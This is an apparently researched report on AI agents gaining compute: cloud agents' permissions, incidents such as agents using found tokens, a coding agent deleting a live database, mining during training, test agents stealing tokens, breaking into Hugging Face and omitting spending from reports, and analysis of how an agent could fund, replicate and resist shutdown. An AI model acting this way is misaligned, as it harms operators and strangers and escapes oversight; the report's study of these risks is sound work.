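| AWS DevOps Agent | Resources across the account | Supported actions; no deletions or attached roles | Every change, once an administrator turns changes on | A read-only role, plus a separate role for changes |
| Azure SRE Agent | Resources in its assigned groups | Almost anything its roles allow, including new resources; no deletions | Review for the agent, Autonomous for incident plans and scheduled tasks | Its own identity, or an administrator's for one operation |
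| Coding agent with the AWS MCP Server | Anything the user can | Anything the user can, including new machines | Depends on the coding agent | The user's |
| Coding agent with infrastructure code | The code, and whatever its credentials reach | Whatever the code describes | Depends on the team's review process | Those of whoever runs the code |

The last column is incomplete, because an agent can also use any credential it finds. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the database and its backups. Railway later recovered the data.

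Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave far wider access to the company's Railway account. Nobody had decided that the agent should be able to reach the live database. The agent was trying to fix a fault and was not trying to acquire resources, but a token that broad might also have let it create services. Microsoft's bans on deletion and on access to stored secrets are aimed at accidents of this kind, but they apply only to Microsoft's own agent. A ban on opening the secret store also would not have hidden a token left in an ordinary file.

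### How common each degree of delegation is

Most of the evidence on how much freedom operators give their agents is indirect. The largest study is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email.

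Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over those 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 percent. The share of general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or run any code, rose from 41 to 50 percent. Software development and other IT work, a category much broader than managing cloud machines, accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads.

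These figures show what agents could do more than what they did. Stein counted installations rather than uses, and could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools) to download data. The study treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server to read logs also adds to the count for any tool on it that restarts machines. It also leaves out servers that a company hosts remotely, as AWS does with its own connector. An agent that asks before every change downloads the same tool as one that never asks, so the rise in action tools can't show how many agents act alone.

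The study also found that the number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which gives more agents a possible way to buy machines from another seller. Over the same period, the share of new MCP servers that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6 to 62 percent, so agents are helping to build the tools that expand what other agents can do.

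Stein cites a survey of agent developers in which 68 percent of those with deployed agents limited how many steps an agent could take before a person intervened, typically to ten or fewer. Such limits only weakly restrict compute, since one step can start hundreds of machines.

Businesses still seem reluctant to let agents make important changes alone. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses require a person to review critical decisions, although many users feel that this defeats the purpose of automation. This is a journalist's description of the market, not a count, but it is consistent with the survey and with the reaction to AWS DevOps Agent. When that agent became generally available, many developers on Reddit asked who would be accountable for what it did (InfoQ, 2026).

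AWS wants to make its customers comfortable with less review. Its new Greenlight service, still a preview in December 2026, lets a customer write rules for an agent and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, summed up the approach: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (quoted in Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). But the proof is only as good as the rules. If a rule allows fifty machines, an agent that launches fifty for the wrong purpose has still followed it.

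### Inside the companies that own the data centres

Some of the most capable models run inside companies that also own enormous amounts of compute. An agent used by Google's engineers, for example, is not a Google Cloud customer. It needs no credit card and no outside seller checks its identity, so the company's internal systems have to supply all the limits.

Google uses a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Google's engineers wrote in 2015 that teams had quotas for important work, but that every user had an unlimited quota at the lowest priority, where jobs ran only if there was room. Google may have changed this since, but under such a policy an agent with an engineer's access could use spare machines without buying anything or bypassing any control.

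Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, uses a rule written by AI to help choose a machine for each job. The rule came from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, in which language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models revise the best ones. Google reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide compute.

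The gain comes from packing jobs more evenly. Suppose a machine has eight processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory free. If Borg gives it a job that needs two cores and all 32 gigabytes, the other six cores sit idle because no job can run without memory. The rule scores each machine by the shares of its free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take, and penalises a mismatch between them. Here the job would take a quarter of the cores and all of the memory, so a machine where the two shares were closer would score better. The recovered compute is capacity Google already owned but could not use.

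AlphaEvolve wrote this rule but does not allocate the machines. The rule is a few lines of code, which Google tested on a simulation of its data centres before using it. Google preferred readable code to a trained neural network because engineers can understand it, predict what it will do and correct it. Once they have approved the rule, it gives the same result every time for the same job and machines. It can't submit jobs of its own or assess whether one team's work deserves more machines.

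An agent that allocated the machines itself would judge each case afresh, so even people who had checked a thousand of its decisions could not be sure of the next. It might also respond to information that the scheduling rule does not use, such as a message from an engineer or a note in a log file. If it could submit jobs as well as assign them to machines, it would be granting its own requests for compute.

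Human review can miss problems even in a fixed rule. It worked well here partly because the program was short and had one measurable aim. Thousands of lines of AI-written scheduling code would be much harder to check, and engineers could have difficulty spotting a preference for certain jobs.

### The case for delegation

Outages often happen when nobody is at a desk. In an example from Microsoft, an alert goes off at 3:47 in the morning because a service is using 94 percent of its memory. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours, that nobody has recently changed the software, and that a restart solved the same problem before. It proposes another restart, which brings memory use down to 42 percent. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service without waiting for approval, while in Review mode somebody has to wake up and click "Approve" first.

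AWS reports that its customer Property Finder now gets from the first alert through diagnosis to a proposed fix in 14 minutes, whereas detecting a problem used to take two to three days. This is a vendor's success story, and the large difference probably reflects a better alert system as well as the agent. The process ends with a pull request, a proposed code change that engineers can review before accepting it. So much of the time saved came from investigation and drafting, which the agent can do without permission to change the live system.

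Agents may also handle some faults better than people do. A tired engineer may miss a pattern across several logs or forget to write down a change, while an agent can search all the logs at once and software can record each command automatically. People are also poor at approving large numbers of requests. If an agent needed a thousand short-lived machines, a person spending 20 seconds on each request would need more than five and a half hours to approve them all. That person would probably start clicking without reading, and the approvals would offer little protection. Garman told Furrier that agents need compute within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review each machine.

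Cost savings are less certain. An agent that finds idle or oversized machines can lower the bill, but InfoQ notes that AWS charges for DevOps Agent by the second while it works, so a long investigation adds to the bill. The benefit of letting an agent act alone depends on the action. Restarting a service at night can end an outage without adding machines, whereas adding machines during a surge in demand may keep a shop online but costs money until someone removes them. An operator could let the agent restart services alone but require approval for new machines above a certain number.

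## Cases of agents using compute no one had approved

Few cases of agents using compute without approval are publicly documented, and the level of detail varies. OpenAI has investigated its own models at length, while other cases are described only in one blog post or a few paragraphs of a technical paper. A large cloud bill or a burst of odd network traffic also seldom shows whether the agent made a mistake, went too far to finish its task, or followed a criminal's instructions.

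### ROME and the mining traffic

ROME is an AI model that Alibaba trained to carry out multi-step programming tasks. Its training included reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform huge numbers of calculations to earn digital coins.

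The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent hadn't been prompted to mine and didn't need to for its tasks. In the most striking case, according to the developers, it also opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened their control.

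ROME diverted GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to training and gained no new hardware. The developers write that this raised their costs, but they don't give an amount. They also don't report how many mining episodes there were, when they happened, how long they lasted or whether they earned any coins. Popular retellings give conflicting dates.

The match in timing makes an unrelated intruder unlikely, since the intruder would have had to act only while the agent was running code. A person could still have caused the mining, for example by hiding a mining program in software that the agent installed. The agent could then have started the program without intending to mine. The logs might settle this by showing whether the model wrote the mining commands, but the developers reproduce none of them. They also don't identify the wallet that would have received the coins. A wallet belonging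 to a criminal group would suggest that a person was responsible, while one that the agent had set up would be much stronger evidence that the agent wanted the money.

The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase recalls instrumental convergence, but they don't identify a goal that the events served. The mining also doesn't look much like a habit learned from rewarded tasks, because it used compute that could have gone to those tasks. Perhaps the model was just trying many different actions, as models do in this kind of training, and a few were harmful. The events recurred over several runs, which suggests they weren't a one-off, but without a count nobody outside Alibaba can tell how strong the tendency was.

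The alarm came from a firewall that watches network traffic, not from monitoring of the model. If ROME had wasted the same GPUs on calculations that sent no traffic outside the server, the firewall might not have flagged anything. The developers responded by building training tasks with hidden hazards and adding examples of an agent handling them safely. Their account of the incident doesn't include a test of whether this stopped the mining.

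### Two surprise bills

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the network's registration site, introducing itself as a friendly AI agent. According to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent wrote that its user had asked it to join the network and index it. The agent had until the following week, when the key to its user's AWS account would expire.

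The members told the agent to read the registration guide. It answered that it couldn't write code in a shared project without its user's explicit permission. It seems to have had no such rule about renting hardware, because it then started five large machines on AWS. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. If the whole bill built up in that one day, the agent was spending about $270 an hour. AWS's budgeting tool usually updates every 8 to 12 hours, so at that rate the operator could have lost between $2,200 and $3,300 before an alert arrived.

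The agent had permission to use the key, which its operator had given it, but it used the key far out of proportion to the task. One member pointed out that existing tools for exploring the network's registry could have supplied part of an index for free. More hardware also couldn't have made a complete scan possible. DN42 uses the internet address block fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁶) addresses. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, and a thousand times as many machines would still need 4 × 10¹⁶ years. An agent that had done this calculation before renting anything would have looked for a narrower task.

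The members noticed the agent at once because it introduced itself, and some worried that it would probe their machines. They also teased it, and Lan Tian describes efforts to waste its outgoing traffic. AWS charges for that traffic, so the members may have caused some of the bill. One member suspected a scam because a message about deadlines and AWS didn't sound much like an agent. Lan Tian could only infer the operator's intentions, so it is hard to know whether the operator had given the agent any instructions about cost.

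In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user reported that the agent reached the limit of the user's subscription and then wrote a program that continued the work through a paid service, which cost $453 in one day. The folder where the agent was working had a settings file containing a key for that service. The user had put the key there for an application, much as someone at PocketOS had created a token for managing web domains.

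The extra compute in this case was use of a model, not a rented machine, and it cost money that the user hadn't agreed to spend. The user had worked with Claude Code for years and had always seen it stop before spending money, so they assumed that Codex would too. They accept some of the blame. The post is one person's account, but the behaviour it describes is easy to understand, because the subscription limit blocked the agent's task and the key offered a way around it.

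### Incidents in the developers' own tests

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network, which charges small fees in test tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had no tokens and no permission to spend any, so it used someone else's. The model considered whether it had permission, decided that the spending was acceptable because the tokens had little real value, and then left it out of its final report. An operator who relied on that report would have known that the task was finished, but not that the model had spent someone else's tokens. OpenAI found out on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs.

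A much larger incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but they used other people's accounts, pooled the computing power of their test runs and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took control of part of another customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. They thus gained compute at two companies that had no part in the test.

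Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intruder. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked the two events the next day. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found more cases of agents reusing strangers' credentials, from both before and after the period their original report covered.

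Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the real systems of three outside organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude needed an account with an online service. It tried and failed to get money for the sign-up, then registered without paying. Software it published from the account ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Claude had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that the environment was staged.

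### Resource acquisition as a warning sign

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, lists unauthorised resource acquisition among the signs that people may be losing control of an AI system, along with behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. IST calls each such behaviour an "indicator" and documented evidence of it in practice an "indication". Its scale runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control).

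IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) applies this scale to the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents and to a third set of tests, by the UK AI Security Institute. In the most serious of those tests, an agent created false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. IST places the incidents at Level 2, which applies when an incident spreads from a test to live systems and several indications converge on the same indicator, in this case unauthorised resource acquisition.

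IST uses this term broadly. It counts the Hugging Face intrusion mainly because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on the internet or on the company's servers, and it also counts the false identities. None of the three descriptions centres on an agent amassing hardware, so a reader who takes "resources" to mean GPUs would misread the rating. The broad definition is still useful for early warning, because an agent usually needs an account or a credential before it can get a machine. An investigator who waited for a large compute bill would notice the problem late.

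In all three sets of tests, IST also found that developers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some way to reach the internet. The missing filters make these tests a poor guide to how often a commercial product would behave this way. The other two conditions are less unusual, since many people let a coding agent use the internet while they do something else, as the Codex user may have done.

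### A mining agent with people behind it

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to take over other people's computers. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, including breaking into systems, stealing credentials and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools for this work.

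The operators planned to use two kinds of stolen compute. The agent looks for AI services left exposed on the internet and uses their models to plan its attacks, a practice known as LLMjacking. Its other tools then install mining software on other victims' machines. Using a stranger's model saves the operators money and helps them avoid getting caught, because any account the model's provider closes belongs to the victim.

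Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The decoy recorded what the agent sent, including its full set of instructions, but didn't run the agent's tools. The evidence therefore shows what the operators designed the agent to do, but not how well it worked. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these came from everyone who contacted it, not only this agent. Poireault doesn't say how many victims there were or how much money was mined, and doesn't name the operators. Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques, but were more concerned that one self-directed agent now combined them, because this lets less skilled attackers run a broad campaign.

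A firewall might detect little difference between this agent's mining and ROME's. But this agent's written instructions show that people wanted it to mine, while Alibaba's developers report that ROME did so without any prompt requesting it.

### Error, overreach and misuse

Most of the cases involve error, in which an agent misjudges what a task requires; overreach, in which it knowingly exceeds its permission to get the task done; or human misuse, in which a person directs it to take compute from others.

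| Case | Who noticed | Known cost | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Diverted GPU time, amount not given | Unclear |
| DN42 scan | The network's members | $6,531.30 | Error |
| Codex session | The user | $453 | Overreach |
| OpenAI's trading app test | OpenAI, in an audit | Test tokens of little value | Overreach |
| Hugging Face incident | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Break-ins and some private data | Overreach |
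| Anthropic's sign-up case | Anthropic, in a review | Unwanted software on 15 computers | Overreach, after a human error |
| Mining agent | Symantec's decoy | Unknown | Human misuse |

Whether an agent made an error or overreached depends on what it knew. The DN42 agent might count as overreaching if its operator had told it to keep costs down. Claude's case is mixed because the prompt gave it false information about the internet connection, but Claude had considered in its reasoning that the attack might be real. ROME doesn't fit any of the three categories well because the mining didn't help with a task and nobody has shown that a person was behind it.

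Overreach seems more likely when the task is very hard. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face incident. Some agents already had the right answer but continued for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

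None of the cases clearly shows an agent gathering compute for a lasting goal of its own. Fortune (2026) made this point about the Hugging Face incident in July, and IST concluded in August that the agents in all three sets of tests seemed focused on their tasks. Both wrote before 26 August, when OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One agent noted that it had drifted from its original exercise.

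This behaviour comes closest of all the recorded cases to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because the agents sought things useful for many purposes. But the group had formed around the test, and OpenAI attributes its communication to habits the models probably picked up when they learned to work in teams. The agents also took on goals from each other without much scrutiny, and an agent that drops its task because another asks for help hardly has a lasting goal.

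ROME's case is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because mining in several runs could also come from a tendency that arises anew in each run. To tell these apart, an investigator would want to know whether the agent kept the coins, spent them on more compute, or tried to carry anything over from one run to the next.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions, 25 of which also involved some deception. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR relies mostly on what companies publish, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. In the best-documented case, OpenAI began shutting down its agents' test runs on 19 July, so nobody knows whether the agents would have kept collecting access once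 they had no task left.

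## What an agent would need to obtain and keep its own compute

The Hugging Face incident ended too soon to show whether the agents could have kept what they took. To run on its own compute, an agent would need a model, money or an account, suitable machines, a working deployment on them, and continued access to all of these. An agent that manages cloud infrastructure already has most of these, but its operator provides them and can withdraw them.

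### What the agent has and what it borrows

An agent that rents access to a model is easy to copy. *Personality self-replicators* (2026) estimates that the files that distinguish one agent from another in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, total about 50 kilobytes. An agent with its owner's cloud credentials can copy these files to a new server in about a second, but the copy still depends on the company that hosts the model.

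An agent that runs on a closed model such as Claude would have to steal the weights or switch to an open-weight model to operate without the company that provides the model. Switching would keep the agent's files and task but not the tendencies that training gave the original model, so the agent would hardly be copying itself.

The agent would also lose some ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. The model-ranking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that the gap had grown from 3 points to 12 on its new index, which relies mostly on private tests. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar work than their scores on public tests suggest.

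An agent can pay for compute through its operator's account. Without that account, it would struggle to open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it could use a cryptocurrency wallet, since anyone who holds the key can spend from it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some sellers of model access and cloud servers already accept cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval, but the people who run its model or servers can still shut down the model or servers.

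An infrastructure agent can already request suitable machines, within its permissions and quota. It can probably also install the software and restart it after a crash, since operators give it this kind of work.

The agent most clearly lacks continued access. Qu and colleagues observe that even an agent with plenty of money stops if someone shuts down the one machine or account it depends on. If the chance of that is, for example, 5 percent each day, the agent has a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 days and a 1 percent chance of lasting 90. A second copy improves the odds unless both copies use the same account, since closing it would stop both.

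### What replication tests have measured

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested many of these abilities separately. The Institute was studying autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. It built 20 families of tasks covering four parts of this process: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new compute, and keeping access to that compute.

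The best of the seven models scored above 50 percent within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely. The Institute expected later models to do much better on it.

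Allowing ten attempts raises these scores considerably. If each attempt is independent and has a 6.7 percent chance of success, a model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but a real provider might close the account after the second.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results now mainly show how fast the scores rose.

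High scores on separate tasks don't show that a model could complete all of them in sequence. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all five about 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, the figure would be 59 percent. In a real attempt, mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. A server misconfigured in the second step might not cause trouble until the fifth, but a test of the fifth step alone would start with a working server.

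The tasks were also simpler than the real actions, and many used simulated companies, which have no fraud department to investigate unusual payments later. The UK AI Security Institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being asked.

The tests may also have underestimated the models. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, while others stopped early or reported work they hadn't done. The Institute designed RepliBench mainly to rule replication out, reasoning that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. As scores rise, the benchmark becomes less able to rule replication out, but replication remains unproven.

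Researchers have since tested longer parts of the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models in a test setting broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them, including along a chain of machines in different places. An agent that did this outside a test would not need money or an account, because the machine's owner would be paying for the compute.

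*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests replication in a setting closer to ordinary cloud work. In one scenario, an automatic process keeps shutting services down to free up resources. In another, the agent has to keep a model service running smoothly as demand changes. Starting more copies of the model may be a legitimate way to do that, so a test of this kind has to check whether the agent stays within its quota and obeys any instruction not to replicate.

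An agent inside an AI company has the least left to obtain, because the model, the GPUs and the credentials are already there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusions may no longer hold for the models these companies use now.

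### What the machines cost

Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour, or $210,240 a year. The $3 price is still realistic for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. Newer chips cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, though this is an implied price and customers may pay less.

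Eight H100s may not be enough, however. Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so eight hold only 640, while sixteen hold 1,280. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes, so eight are enough.

| Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs at a round price | $3.00 | $24.00 | $210,240 |
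| 16 H100s, transaction price | $2.74 | $43.84 | $384,038 |
| 16 H100s, advertised price | $3.53 | $56.48 | $494,765 |
| 8 B200s, implied price | $9.52 | $76.16 | $667,162 |

The agent could save money by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The model would then fit on eight H100s, which cost about $192,000 a year at the transaction price. A larger model would need more memory and cost more.

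One copy of the weights can serve many agents. Sixteen H100s have 280 gigabytes of memory left after the model is loaded. If each agent needs seven gigabytes for the text it is working on, 40 agents fit, at about $1.10 an hour each. The real number depends on the model, the length of the text and how slow the responses can be. But the bill is the same for one agent as for 40, so the first agent has to pay the full $43.84 an hour, or $1,052 a day, until others can share the cost.

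The GPUs are also only part of the bill. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue R over some period at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. An agent that hosts its own model pays for the GPUs even when it has no work, while one that rents a model pays mainly for what it uses. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, in certain configurations. At that rate, running it around the clock would cost about $8,760 a year, less than a fortieth of the rent on sixteen H100s. A lone agent therefore has a strong financial reason to keep renting its model from a company that can cut off its access.

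Sixteen GPUs are also very few by the standards of a large developer. Elon Musk's xAI had about 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in 2024. Even one percent of that number, 1,000 GPUs, would cost an agent $24 million a year at the October transaction price.

### Agents that are supposed to pay their own way

Some people have given agents wallets to see whether the agents can cover these costs. One template for such agents is Automaton, made by a project called Conway. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in February 2026 that the program monitors its wallet balance and that an agent stops running if it doesn't earn enough. This rule gives the agent a reason to earn money, but the agent still has to find customers.

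In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, 21.5 USDC (a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit) and the job of paying for itself. According to *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, the developer's application for funding to continue the work, the wallet held 22.61 USDC after a month. The agent had earned $1.11, while the server cost around $10 a day. A month of server time would therefore cost about 270 times what the agent earned. (The developer puts the shortfall at 125 times, which doesn't match these figures.)

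Poor work doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agent entered 50 submissions for bounties, which are small paid tasks that people post and anyone can attempt. None was rejected, and two came first, one against 128 people. All its income came from bounties, and it never sold anything.

The developer then checked how much buyers were spending. A registry for x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services, had 15,155 listings on 21 August and about $32,000 in sales over 30 days. One gift card service accounted for 68 percent of those sales, and the median listing took in two cents a month. An agent that made every sale in the registry would have earned just enough to rent sixteen H100s for the same 30 days. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services and had never recorded a contract.

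samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives a similar account. The blog is written in the voice of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day, and the title gives its results. All the income came from one contract in the second week. One publishing platform banned the agent's account, another suspended it, and a marketplace for agents turned down every bid. These are self-reported figures from a blog that asks readers for donations, but the lost accounts illustrate how an agent can lose its income while its server is still running.

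Both agents depended on people to fund them. The Polish developer provided the first money, the server and the goal, and must have paid the server bill from outside the wallet, since the wallet's balance rose. samiopenlife spent 47 times what it earned, so somebody else was paying for the model. Either agent would have stopped within days if it had depended on its own income.

Other results are better but harder to interpret. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it could cover the $168 a week it costs to rent a cheap model at a dollar an hour, but one good week is weak evidence of a steady income. They also cite 2025 tests in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard, though agents have improved since. The Polish case suggests that finding someone who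 will pay may now be a bigger obstacle than doing the work.

Agents connected to cryptocurrency projects have held far larger sums. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 projects and studied ten investment agents closely. Their treasuries held over $30 million in gains on paper, while the people who bought their tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. Most of the agents didn't trade on their own. $30 million would rent sixteen H100s for 78 years, though it is doubtful that the treasuries could sell their holdings at the stated value. The quickest way for an agent to afford GPUs might therefore be to attract speculators, which might depend little on the agent's own work.

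A program may not need a language model to rent its own servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that use bitcoin to rent more servers, which inherit rules about how to spend. A person starts the first server, and the network is meant to grow from there without help. The researchers ran the software on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so they tested whether the mechanism works but not whether real customers would pay for it.

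### Whether a small foothold could grow

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* (2024) that the threshold for an agent to sustain itself is low. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and the agent can reliably earn that much, it can pay for itself. If it earns more, it can pay for a copy, which can do the same. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought that by then they might be as hard to eliminate as an endemic virus.

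The copies' growth rate depends on their profit margin. Suppose a group of agents starts with sixteen GPUs, pays its rent a month ahead and spends all its profit on more machines. With a margin of 10 percent over costs, the group grows by 10 percent a month and takes more than seven and a half years to reach 100,000 GPUs. If its revenue were twice its costs, it would get there in 13 months. The calculation assumes the agents can always find more customers and more GPUs, which becomes less plausible as the group grows.

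Shutdowns slow this growth or reverse it. Qu and colleagues express the condition for growth as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies have to appear faster than people remove old ones. If providers closed a tenth of the machines each month, the group with a 10 percent margin would shrink by 1 percent a month. The condition assumes that takedowns happen at a steady rate, but a hundred agents that rent the same model could all stop on the day its provider recognised them.

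One commenter replied to Segerie that competition would remove the profit. If an agent can sell its work for more than its compute costs, so can a company that runs the same kind of agent legally, with a bank account and a customer service address. Companies would keep adding agents until the price of the work fell to the cost of the compute, leaving a rogue agent no profit to spend on copies of itself. The commenter didn't find this very comforting, because the companies might hand over more and more of their own operations to agents.

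Another reply was that rogue agents would have to keep evading people who were trying to shut them down, while improving as fast as the leading developers with far less compute. If they started spending a lot of money, they would also have to fool the police. On this view, the agents that companies deploy on purpose, including some that do sensitive work, are a greater concern than a few rogue agents.

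Theft is the main way around the cost argument. An agent that takes over other people's machines pays no rent and doesn't need to make a profit, and one participant in the discussion suggested that a skilled enough hacker could get more compute than the leading developers. The May 2026 replication results make the theft of individual machines more credible, but they don't show that an agent could keep control of thousands of them. GPUs that can run a large model are expensive and in demand, so their owners have good reason to check whether someone else is using them.

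Keeping a few copies running is much easier than growing. *Personality self-replicators* lists several ways to stop an agent that rents its model: the host can close the server, the model's provider can block its requests, payment companies can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent program. Each becomes harder if the agent uses open weights and spreads its copies across several hosts. The post compares such agents to computer viruses and gives the example of Emotet, malicious software that police from eight countries shut down together in 2021 but that was spreading again within a year.

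Qu and colleagues similarly think that central control by cloud providers and governments would affect how common self-funding agents become but couldn't rule them out. This seems right, and it is compatible with both sides of the dispute. The cost calculation and the meagre earnings so far are strong evidence against rapid growth, but much weaker evidence against a single agent sustaining itself on a small server with a rented model. Such an agent needs about $24 a day, which it might get from a donor, a scam or an owner who has forgotten to cancel a card.

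The balance could also shift if developers slowed down. In the discussion of Segerie's post, one participant worried that rogue agents might then catch up with the leading companies, because no agreement to pause would bind the agents. But governments that could enforce a pause on the largest developers could probably also restrict who rents GPUs, and an agent with sixteen GPUs would start very far behind.

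## Limits an operator can set on its own agents

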